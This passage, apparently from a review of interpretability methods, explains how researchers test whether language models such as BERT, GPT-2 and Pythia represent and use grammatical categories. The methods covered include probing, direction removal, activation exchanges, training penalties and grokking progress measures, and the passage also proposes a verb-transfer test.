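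### Teaching a model a new word

In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, Kim and Smolensky (2021) adapted an experiment with infants to the fully trained BERT-large. BERT's vocabulary includes about 1,000 placeholder tokens whose vectors training leaves at their random starting values. Kim and Smolensky used two of these as new words, which we can call *blick* and *dax*, and gave the model one sentence with each, such as *A blick needs two people* and *She dax at the group*. They froze every weight except the two words' vectors, so the model could learn where to place *blick* and *dax* among the words it already had, but nothing new about English.

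They then hid a noun or a verb in other sentences and compared the probabilities the model gave the two new words in the gap. The model was correct if the more probable word was *blick* in place of a noun and *dax* in place of a verb. A model that always gave the same word the higher probability would score 50% overall.

BERT chose correctly 88% of the time for nouns and verbs, but only 67% for nouns and adverbs. It also learned slowly, needing an average of 51 passes through the two sentences, whereas an English speaker often needs to hear a word only once.

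Kim and Smolensky consider success on this test necessary for abstraction but not sufficient. The vector for *blick* might have ended up close to that of one familiar noun, causing the model to treat the two words alike. They suggest checking whether a whole region of vectors would work equally well.

In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) did something close to this. They reduced BERT's word vectors to two dimensions and tracked the new words as the model learned them. Each new noun moved towards the area occupied by 500 familiar nouns, wherever it started, and words from the other categories behaved similarly. Misra and Kim then made new words without any learning, by picking random points from each category's area, converting them back into full word vectors and giving them to BERT.

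| Categories | Vectors learned from one sentence each (Kim and Smolensky) | Vectors picked from the category's area (Misra and Kim) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88% | 81% |
| Noun, adjective | 83% | 80% |
| Noun, adverb | 67% | 89% |
| Verb, adjective | 87% | 70% |
| Verb, adverb | 79% | 87% |
| Adjective, adverb | 71% | 93% |

Random points from the area work, so success doesn't depend on copying one particular noun. BERT had trouble learning new adverbs from a single sentence, but did well when given a vector from the right area. The results in the first experiment may therefore be weak because the area is hard to find, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

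Misra and Kim conclude that abstraction and stored examples can be compatible explanations, because the areas consist of familiar words. Their result shows that a word's position among other words governs how BERT uses it. As with *wug*, however, the result doesn't rule out analogy.

Both studies used fully trained models. The method would also work at a checkpoint, because the researcher can freeze that checkpoint's weights and train only the new vectors. If the model failed the test, it might have no region of its vector space for nouns, or the training of the new vectors might not have found that region. Choosing vectors from the region around familiar nouns would help distinguish these explanations.

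### Removing a direction

Another way to test use is to delete the category from the activations and see how much worse the predictions become. If *v* is a vector of length 1 that points in the category's direction, the researcher replaces each activation *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

The product *h*·*v* measures how far the activation extends along *v*, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. With *v* = (0.8, 0.6), four words might change like this:

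| Word | Activation | *h*·*v* | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | (3, 1) | 3 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| *table* | (1.8, 2.6) | 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| *walk* | (−0.2, −1.4) | −1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| *run* | (−1.4, 0.2) | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Before the removal, both nouns have a value of 3 along *v* and both verbs have −1. Afterwards, no probe can separate the nouns from the verbs, but *dog* still differs from *table*.

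In a real model, other directions usually carry the category too. So in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT-base, whose activations have 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted a hidden word correctly. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

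| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words predicted before | After random deletion | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 84.4% | 240 | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 78.3% | 675 | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.5% | 35 | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Deleting the directions that encode the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 points, compared with about 2 for random directions, so its predictions depended on something in those directions. A probe could also identify the start of a phrase with accuracy far above the 59% expected from guessing, but deleting this information hardly affected BERT's predictions. Either BERT never uses it or it has finished using it by the last layer. Deleting it from the middle layers did have some effect, which favours the second explanation.

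Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had deleted more than the parts of speech. They gave the correct tag back to the model as extra numbers and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%, which they took as a sign that the deletion was selective. But the correct tag gives information about the hidden word that BERT originally had to infer from the context, so it could also make up for the loss of other information.

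The evidence for nouns is much weaker than the overall figures suggest. After the researchers deleted the 12 tags, accuracy on determiners such as *the* fell from 82% to 17%, and accuracy on conjunctions such as *and* fell from 78% to 4%. BERT often put words like *rotate* in their place. For nouns, accuracy fell only from 43% to 34%, and random deletion accounted for nearly half of that drop.

In another test, they deleted only the distinction between nouns and all other words. Overall accuracy fell by 1.2 points, from 57.0% to 55.8%, only slightly more than the drop of up to 0.9 points from deleting random directions. BERT may not need this distinction at the last layer if the meaning of the sentence already suggests particular nouns, or if BERT can still rule out verbs and determiners separately.

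The method removes only what a linear probe can find. In one version of the experiment, when Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of it. Deleting a category from an early layer may therefore have little effect, even if the model relies on the category later, because the model rebuilds it.

### Smaller deletions with LEACE

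Deleting 240 of 768 directions can easily damage other information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the activations as little as possible on average while making their covariance with the label zero. For a yes-or-no category, zero covariance means that members and non-members have the same average activation.

The calculation is simplest if the researcher knows the label of every word. Let *z* be 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, and let *p* be the proportion of nouns. The formula then reduces to

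*x*′ = *x* − (*m*₁ − *m*₀)(*z* − *p*)

where *m*₁ is the average activation of nouns and *m*₀ that of other words. Suppose a quarter of the words are nouns, with *m*₁ = (4, 1) and *m*₀ = (0, 1). Every noun moves by (−3, 0) and every other word by (1, 0), so both groups now average (1, 1). Differences within each group stay the same.

Once fitted, the ordinary version doesn't need labels for new words. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that, for a yes-or-no category, it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes at most one direction. This causes less incidental damage than repeated probing, so it is better suited to a single category such as noun.

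But equal averages don't guarantee that the category is gone. A later layer might still recover it with a non-linear calculation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score may rank members above non-members more often than chance.

### Keeping only what the predictions need

Researchers can also do the reverse of deletion, keeping a small part of the activations and discarding the rest. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, 2026) did this at eight checkpoints and six layers of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo.

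At each checkpoint, they split the activations into components using four standard methods. They gave each component a setting between 0 (discard) and 1 (keep), and optimised these settings with a penalty for keeping too much. They then put the reduced activations back into the model and measured its predictions on new text. They repeated this with different goals for the settings. The results below are medians across the seven models:

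| What the settings had to preserve | Amount kept | Change in predictions | Accuracy lost | Variation in activations lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 73.0% | 0.9% | 0.4 points | 22% |
| What a simple readout can decode | 83.4% | 1.4% | 0.5 points | 27% |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.8 points | 96% |

The amount kept is the sum of the settings divided by the number of components. The change in predictions is the divergence between the old and new probabilities, divided by the model's original loss.

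Preserving the model's own predictions took less than a tenth of what preserving the decodable information took. To explain the gap, Bernas and colleagues show that for small changes

harm to predictions ≈ ½ × sensitivity × squared error

The sensitivity depends on the direction of the error. An error of 10 in a direction with sensitivity 0.001 raises the loss by 0.05, whereas an error of 1 in a direction with sensitivity 1 raises it by 0.5. A researcher can therefore distort activations heavily in directions that later layers barely use, with little effect on the loss, and a probe might find nouns in those same directions.

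The study does not show when any particular category becomes useful. The components have no names, and each checkpoint has its own set, so one can't follow a component through training. Bernas and colleagues also used only one penalty strength, and they say their results don't give onset times.

In the Pythia models and OLMo, the reduced activations disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints, but the trend was reversed in the smaller of two EuroBERT models. The increase in Pythia may be because early predictions largely follow word frequencies, which the model can reproduce without much information about the context.

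To apply the method to nouns, a researcher could check whether a noun probe still works on the part of the activations that preserves predictions. If the probe failed at one checkpoint and worked at the next, the model might have started using the category between them. Deleting the category at both checkpoints would test this further.

### Exchanging activations between sentences

Removing a direction can leave an activation in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Exchanging the value along that direction for one from another sentence reduces this risk.

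Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a set of 29 such tests. One of them uses the beginnings *The authors near the senators*, after which the model should predict *are*, and *The author near the senators*, after which it should predict *is*. The researcher runs the model on both and copies the value along one direction from the singular sentence into the plural one:

new activation = *h*(plural) + (*h*(singular)·*v* − *h*(plural)·*v*)*v*

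If *authors* has a value of 3 along *v* and *author* has −1, the exchange changes the value for *authors* to −1 and leaves the rest of its representation unchanged. If the model then gives *is* a higher probability than *are*, it uses that direction to choose the verb.

The size of the effect is a log odds-ratio:

effect = ln [*p*(*are*)/*p*(*is*) before × *p*(*is*)/*p*(*are*) after]

Suppose the probabilities of *are* and *is* were 0.20 and 0.05 before the exchange, and 0.05 and 0.20 afterwards. The effect is ln(4 × 4), or about 2.8. If the exchange changed nothing, the effect would be 0.

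Arora and colleagues compared several ways of choosing *v* in Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average effect was 0.03 for a random direction and 3.7 for a linear probe's direction, so the probes' directions did influence predictions. Distributed alignment search reached 10.7, but it chooses the direction that best produces the desired change, so it might create a connection that the model doesn't normally use.

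To check for this, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct answers with arbitrary ones, so that an exchange had to make the model predict *dog* or *give*, which have nothing to do with the difference between the sentences. After they subtracted the effect on this control task, the probe scored 4.2 and distributed alignment search 3.3. Subtraction can raise a score because the effect on the control task can be negative. Much of distributed alignment search's apparent advantage had come from its ability to force almost any output.

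They then repeated the exchanges at earlier checkpoints of the same model for two difficult constructions other than agreement. One was the use of *any*, which needs a negative word earlier in sentences like *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any*. At step 1,000, exchanges had an effect at the main verb and at the final position. At step 2,000, they also had an effect at the auxiliary *has*, and at step 3,000, at *that* as well. The model seems to have learned to carry the negation to the end of the sentence through more intermediate positions.

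The second construction, a question word that leaves a gap later in the sentence, took longer to learn, and the main verb became part of the route only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns both constructions in discrete stages. But Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in this period, so a change spread over several hundred steps would look just as abrupt.

Their search also found some effect in the untrained network. A researcher who dates an onset to the first checkpoint with any effect would therefore conclude that the model used the category from step 0. To date the use of plurals, the researcher would have to run the agreement exchanges at each checkpoint and subtract the effect on the control task. The relative indirect effect that Bayazit and colleagues measured is close to this, but it measures the effect of removing a plural feature, not whether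 a singular value would reverse the choice of verb.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

Exchanging activations along a single direction assumes that the model encodes the category linearly. Without this assumption, a researcher could transform the activations with a flexible non-linear map, exchange part of the result, transform it back, and check whether the network behaves as a proposed algorithm would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, a perfect match exists between practically any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, so a match alone would not show that the network implements the algorithm.

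The proof relies on different sentences normally producing different activations. Pimentel and colleagues' objection to probes relies on the same fact, and Tiago Pimentel is an author of both papers. Because the activations differ, an unrestricted map can treat each one separately. It can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable should have and, after the exchange, convert the result into whatever activation produces the right answer. The algorithm is then in the map rather than the model, just as a category can be in a probe. The theorem also assumes that, at every layer, some activation can produce each answer, which seems to hold in practice.

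Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. In sentences like *Anna and Ben were at the bar. Ben gave it to*, a model should predict *Anna*. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They swapped this variable between sentences in Pythia models and counted how often the prediction changed as the algorithm required. With a powerful non-linear map, the match was perfect even in models with random weights.

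The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight non-linear layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including step 0, so it couldn't have shown when learning happened. Simpler maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

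Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem proves only that a matching map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work for new sentences. This weakens the theorem as an objection to actual studies, but it doesn't explain the experimental results, because the maps were scored on new examples of the same kind.

A more practical reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to these, so it doesn't directly undermine the exchanges in *CausalGym* or deletions along a line. But the restriction needs a justification, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If a partly trained model encoded plurals non-linearly at first, a linear exchange would make it seem to start using them later than it did. The restriction also isn't a complete safeguard, since Arora and colleagues found effects in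 an untrained network using just one direction.

Control tasks help here, as they do with probes. A researcher can also take the direction from a probe or from the difference between two averages. Neither method fits anything to the model's predictions, so an effect is much harder to explain as a product of searching for one.

Alternatively, researchers could report how complex a map has to be at each checkpoint. In the Pythia experiment, the complexity needed fell during training, and that trend may be more informative than a perfect score from one powerful map. However, Sutter and colleagues argue that without an assumption about how networks encode information, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

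### Changing the training itself

Tests on a saved model can show what structure it uses then, but not whether it needed that structure to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by changing how they trained BERT-base models.

A transformer combines information from different words through a mechanism called attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every word a set of weights that determine how much that word draws on the others. In trained BERT models, some heads specialise in linking a word to its neighbours in the syntax tree, such as a verb to its object.

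In ordinary training, these links appeared abruptly. The loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the syntactic heads formed at the start of that drop. Accuracy on the minimal pairs in BLiMP jumped soon afterwards. This order suggests that syntactic attention leads to better grammar, but something else could have caused both. Across models trained with different random seeds, the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability.

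Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between syntactic neighbours

They identified the neighbours with an automatic parser and, for each pair, used the largest attention weight any head gave to the link. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three models under each condition, each with a different seed.

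When the penalty applied throughout training, the abrupt rise in grammatical accuracy did not occur, and the models ended up worse at predicting words. The reward made syntactic attention appear sooner and improved word predictions early on, but worsened them later. Syntactic attention therefore seems necessary for learning grammar well, but increasing it doesn't always improve the model.

The penalty's effect also depended on when it ended. Models trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps went on to do better than ordinary models, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The worst time to lift the penalty was around step 6,000, when the penalised models showed a sudden improvement of their own. If the penalty continued past this point, performance suffered and syntactic attention stayed blocked long after the penalty ended.

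Chen and colleagues suggest that the models have another useful strategy that competes with syntactic attention, and that a short delay gives that strategy time to develop. This is plausible, but the results don't identify the other strategy. The penalty may have blocked more than syntax, because attention between a verb and its object also carries information about meaning, such as which things people eat. Penalising attention between equally close words with no syntactic link would help show how much of the damage was specific to syntax.

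The experiment concerned relations between words, not categories like noun. A researcher could adapt it by penalising any difference between the average activations of nouns and other words during training, then testing how the model handles invented words and verb agreement at later checkpoints. If the model failed both tests, the category would probably be necessary for learning these skills. If it still passed, it might not need the category, or it might have learned to encode the category in a non-linear way that the penalty didn't affect.

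## What activations add to behavioural evidence

A researcher who sees only a model's outputs can compare the probabilities it gives to words and sentences. Access to the model's activations also lets them train probes, look for features and intervene. Looking inside a model is useful mainly because the two kinds of evidence often lead to different conclusions, though it isn't always clear which to believe.

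### Syntax probes and grammatical choices

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that score higher on syntax probes also make better grammatical choices. They tested 32 fully trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, OLMo and RoBERTa. They measured grammatical choices with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, grouped into 13 grammatical phenomena.

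They trained three probes on each model's activations to recover dependency trees. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second was a variant that rotates the activations and then rescales each dimension. The third predicted which word each word depends on, so it also had to predict the direction of each link. They subtracted each word's initial vector from its activations, which made it harder for the probes to rely on the word itself.

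A model with good activations in general might do well on both measures even if the two measures were unrelated. The team therefore added a control probe that did not involve syntax. It predicted the distance between two words of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context.

The structural probe's scores explained about 5% of the differences between models in BLiMP accuracy, after adjustment for chance. The variant explained 3.5% and the third probe explained nothing. None of these results was statistically significant. Of the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement (*himself* or *herself*) showed a significant relation, with the first two probes explaining 27% and 36% of the differences. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so a single correlation of this kind is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

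The choice between *is* and *are* depends mainly on the link between subject and verb, so the whole tree may be the wrong thing to measure. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked whether the structural probe found that link in four difficult sets of sentences. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. They would match in 50% of cases if each were right half the time, independently of the other.

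The models may choose the verb without using anything like a dependency tree, or they may encode the tree in a way that these probes miss. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes tend to attach a verb to whichever noun is next to it, so probe error is another possible explanation. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

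The comparison also has limited statistical power. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and the one for the structural probe was about 0.28. A strong relation is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

Repeating the comparison across the checkpoints of one model would probably give a much higher correlation, because probe scores and grammatical accuracy both rise during training, as almost any two measures of a model's progress do. The scores and accuracy would correlate even if the model never used the information the probe decodes.

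### Grammaticality and sentence probability

A sentence's probability also depends on its length, its words and how plausible it is. *The key to the cabinets are on the table* is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so it may be more probable than a grammatical sentence about something unusual. Minimal pairs avoid much of this problem by keeping the rest of the sentence the same, but a researcher still can't use them to determine whether a single sentence is grammatical.

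Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for information about grammaticality in activations. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and made a damaged copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. In a check of 5,000 pairs, a language model classified about 94% of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical. The researchers then trained a linear probe to tell originals from copies using the activation at the last token, which is usually a full stop.

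The team tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written or collected, which contain subtler mistakes. They used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe did better on three English test sets than the models' own token probabilities, averaged over each sentence. It did worse on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, as one would hope from a probe for grammar.

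The probe also worked in languages other than English, although its training sentences were all English. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Language | Measure | Model's probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | AUC | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Russian | AUC | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | AUC | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Dutch | AUC | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch | Accuracy on minimal pairs | 0.86 | 0.84 |

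The two Dutch results come from the same sentences. The probe is better at ranking unrelated sentences, but the probabilities are slightly better at choosing within a pair. All four models the team tested on Dutch showed this reversal, so whether activations or outputs seem to contain more grammar depends on which comparison is used.

Probe scores correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probabilities (0.09 to 0.47), and adding sentence probability to the probe's input did not consistently improve its performance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have, to some extent, learned a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differs from probability.

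However, the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples, while the probabilities were used without labels. Averaging over tokens also hides local mistakes. If a 20-token sentence contains a verb form that is 55 times less probable than the correct one, the average log probability falls by only (ln 55)/20, or about 0.2, and ordinary differences between sentences can easily be larger than that. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained with the same labels on the list of token probabilities. If it matched the probe, the outputs would already contain the information.

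In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used a simpler probe on 25 models, the smallest with 14 million parameters. The probe's direction is the average activation for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. They found that this direction carried over to many other grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, to other languages.

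Studies of categories could also copy a control that probes the token before a grammatical mistake. *These dogs like to jump* and *These dogs likes to jump* are identical up to the verb, so a probe at *dogs* should find no difference. Across many such sets of sentences, probes at the token before the mistake scored within 3 points of probes trained on shuffled labels.

Neither study tells us when grammaticality emerges. Wang and colleagues examined only final checkpoints and leave the question to later work.

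### Progress before a sudden improvement

Some small networks get all their training examples right early on but fail on new ones until much later, when they suddenly improve. This is called grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network quickly memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but it answered most other pairs wrongly until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

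The team worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into waves of five frequencies *k* and combines them. The score of each possible answer *c* for *a* + *b* is then roughly a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

For 100 + 20, the correct answer 7 makes *a* + *b* − *c* equal to 113, so all five cosines are 1 and their sum is 5. For the wrong answer 8, the sum is about −2 with the network's frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

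Knowing this, the team could look for the method at earlier points in training. The restricted loss is the error that remains when only the five frequencies are kept in the network's output scores. The excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Removing a few frequencies should do little harm to a network that has only memorised the training pairs.

| Epochs | Training pairs | New pairs | What the two measures show |
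|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Learned | Mostly wrong | The network doesn't use the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Right | Mostly wrong | Removing the frequencies does more and more harm, and keeping only them works better and better |
| 9,400–14,000 | Right | Sudden improvement | The general method is in place, and the memorised answers fade |

The network moved from one method to another over 8,000 epochs while its accuracy hardly changed, so someone who saw only its answers would have missed the shift. But the two measures that revealed it use the network's output scores, and anyone with the complete scores for every pair could have calculated both measures without looking at the activations. Studying the inside of the network was valuable because it showed the team which pattern to look for.

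The frequencies also come from the finished network. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive progress measures like this one from the final mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Like a fixed probe, such a measure can miss an early method that the network later abandoned. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

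The review describes a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. The circuits differ in how efficiently they use the network's weights, which matters because training penalises large weights. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in grammar. They trained small language models, mainly one with 60 million parameters, for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. For each BLiMP pair, they took the shortest phrase containing both the contrast and the words that determine which version is grammatical, and checked whether either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

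For five of the six phenomena that suited the method, the models reached 80% accuracy on phrases from the training text before they reached it on other phrases. Randomly dividing the phrases into groups of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long. There was no lag for the sixth phenomenon, which the team left out of the main analysis.

We would expect this from a model that learns specific phrases first and generalises later. But phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, and the random divisions don't control for that. A model that learned common words first could show the same lag. The direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences also became more reliable for the unseen phrases over this period. The activations therefore changed along with behaviour, but the study doesn't establish that they changed first.

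### Concepts that ordinary prompts don't elicit

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied a small model that generates images from numerical descriptions. They trained it on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and tested whether it could generate small blue circles, a combination absent from the training data.

With ordinary descriptions, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles after about 8,000 steps and others never did. Strengthening the component for blue inside the model produced them in every run from about step 6,000, but not before. The intervention therefore depended on something the model had learned by then.

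Exaggerating the colour in the description worked from about the same step. This doesn't require access to activations, so an observer who tried enough unusual inputs would have discovered the ability too. The gap between 6,000 and 8,000 steps is the difference between when the model passes an unusual test and when it passes the usual one.

To find out what the model learned last, the team took the part of a finished model that processes descriptions and put it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary descriptions then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions. The model seems to have been able to combine size and colour before it learned to connect the description to that ability.

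Park and colleagues saw a larger gap with photographs of faces. In 2 million training steps, the model never learned to produce women with hats from ordinary descriptions, but interventions began to work at around step 500,000. They compare this to the distinction between competence and performance in cognitive science, where a person may know something without showing it in a given situation. They also contrast their result with grokking. In Nanda's network the general method grew gradually, whereas here even the hidden ability appeared suddenly. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple artificial images.

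A failed prompt is poor evidence that a partly trained language model lacks a category. A checkpoint might group *dog* with *table* but not yet use the grouping to choose verbs. Behavioural tests with Kim and Smolensky's invented words could reveal such a grouping, as could interventions on the model's activations.

Later work shows that finished language models can also have internal information that never reaches the output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude models to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence. The word's representation was stronger than usual in the middle layers, but in Opus 4 and 4.1 it had faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote.

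*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tries to explain such differences by splitting the effect of an internal structure into the three factors in its title. In its experiments, capacity closely predicted how much intervening along the structure would change the model's predictions.

### What follows from direct access

These cases support an argument with four premises:

1. The same outputs are compatible with several internal organisations. A model that chooses the right verb for 500 nouns might have a plural class, might rely on word endings or might have learned each noun separately.
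2. These organisations differ in their activations or in how they respond to interventions, so direct access can rule some of them out. If changing one direction reverses the choice of verb for all 500 nouns, the model doesn't rely on 500 unrelated facts.
3. To read a category from activations, a researcher needs a readout (such as a probe or a feature), a label for what it finds and a standard for when the model counts as having the category.
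4. Reasonable choices of these three can lead to different conclusions about the same activations.

It follows that access to activations narrows the possibilities but can't decide by itself whether a model has the category noun.

The first premise becomes weaker as the observer sees more outputs. GPT-2 small, for example, multiplies a final activation of 768 numbers by a matrix to get scores for about 50,000 tokens. Someone who knows the matrix and all the probabilities can in general work backwards to the activation. If *dog* and *table* led to exactly the same predictions in the same context, their final activations would also have to be the same. A probe on the final activation therefore partly repeats the behavioural test. Activations add more when they come from earlier layers, where words can be grouped in ways that the predictions don't reveal, and when the researcher alters them.

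The third premise still applies to methods that don't need a probe or labels, such as sparse autoencoders. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes observing the geometry of activations directly as more precise than following probe scores. But the researcher still chooses a readout and a standard when deciding which layer to examine, which words to compare, and how close together the nouns must be to count as a group.

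### Which circularity disappears and which moves

Direct access to activations removes one serious form of circularity. Training all but guarantees that a model will predict nouns after *the*, but it doesn't explicitly require the middle layers to represent *dog* and *table* similarly, or the choice of verb to depend on a direction those representations share. A test for either property could come out negative, so a positive result is informative.

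Replacing activations can also help researchers detect misleading cues. For example, a model may seem to recognise relative clauses only because one group of sentences contains *thinks*. A researcher can test this by replacing the activation at *thinks* and checking whether the difference between the groups disappears.

Using activations doesn't remove the circularity of labels, because a probe can still recover whatever property of English the researcher chose as the label. A sufficiently flexible readout can even create the structure it appears to find in the model, as the non-linear maps did for Pythia models with random weights.

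The result can also depend on the standard of evidence, so a researcher who picks the standard after seeing the data can influence the conclusion. Suppose a probe at some checkpoint identifies 92% of unseen nouns, but exchanging the noun direction between sentences changes only 3% of the model's predictions. The category is decodable at this checkpoint, but there is little evidence that the model uses it.

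As with behavioural tests, the remedy is to fix these choices first and hold some evidence back. *Before the Choice* (2026), which examines whether models represent options they don't choose, says researchers should check that their instrument is sensitive enough to find the structure and isn't just reconstructing the answer from the prompt. They should also report exploratory results separately from confirmatory ones. The paper leaves open whether the model uses the content that a probe finds.

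### A test for transfer between verbs

In the dispute over GPT-2's verb classes, Jian and Manning took the order of onsets as evidence of abstraction, but Houghton and Kapatsinski showed that pure memorisers can produce the same order. They write that settling the question will require methods beyond comparing onsets.

A pure memoriser is defined as a learner that passes no information between verbs, which suggests a test. A researcher could train a checkpoint a little further on sentences with one verb and measure what changes for other verbs. This test is our own inference, not a published experiment.

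The researcher would choose a noun that is unlikely after all the verbs, such as *pencil*, and train one copy of the checkpoint on sentences like *They sold the land to the pencil*. A second copy would train on sentences like *They walked to the pencil*. The word vectors should stay frozen, because otherwise the model might just learn that *pencil* is now the name of a person or a place. The researcher would then measure how much the log probability of *pencil* had changed after two verbs that were not in the extra training. The results might look like this:

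| Extra training | Change after *They give it to the* | Change after *They go to the* |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with *sell* | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Sentences with *walk* | +0.5 | +1.0 |

In a pure memoriser, all four numbers would be 0. In a model that had only learned to expect *pencil* after *to the*, they would all rise by similar amounts. To isolate the transfer that follows the verb classes, the researcher would calculate

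½[(1.2 − 0.7) + (1.0 − 0.5)] = 0.5

The researcher needs both kinds of extra training because one verb may be easier to influence than the other. They could use many verbs and nouns to check whether the result holds beyond a few examples.

Someone with access to the weights could estimate the transfer at every checkpoint without further training. For one small step of plain gradient descent,

change for *give* ≈ η(*g*_sell · *g*_give)

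Here η is the learning rate, and each *g* is the gradient for one verb. Each gradient lists how much a small change in each weight would change the log probability of *pencil* after that verb. The product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A pure memoriser has separate weights for each verb, so no weight has a non-zero entry in both gradients, and the product is 0.

GPT-2 would probably show some transfer even at step 0, so the researcher should look for the point where transfer from *sell* to *give* becomes clearly stronger than transfer from *sell* to *go*. Checkpoints differ in how easily training changes them, so the researcher should divide each change by the change for the trained verb.

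Selective transfer would rule out the pure memorisers in Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations, but it wouldn't prove that the model has an abstract class. *Give* and *sell* occur in similar contexts, so an exemplar learner that draws analogies between similar verbs would also transfer information between them, as might a network that uses similar weights for similar words.

To separate similarity from class membership, the researcher could compare verbs from different classes that occur in contexts equally similar to those of *sell*. If the *to*-dative verbs still changed more, similarity alone would be a less likely explanation. The researcher could then remove the direction that separates the two classes in the activations and repeat the test. If this eliminated the extra transfer but removing random directions did not, the model would be using that direction to extend what it learned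 about one verb to others.
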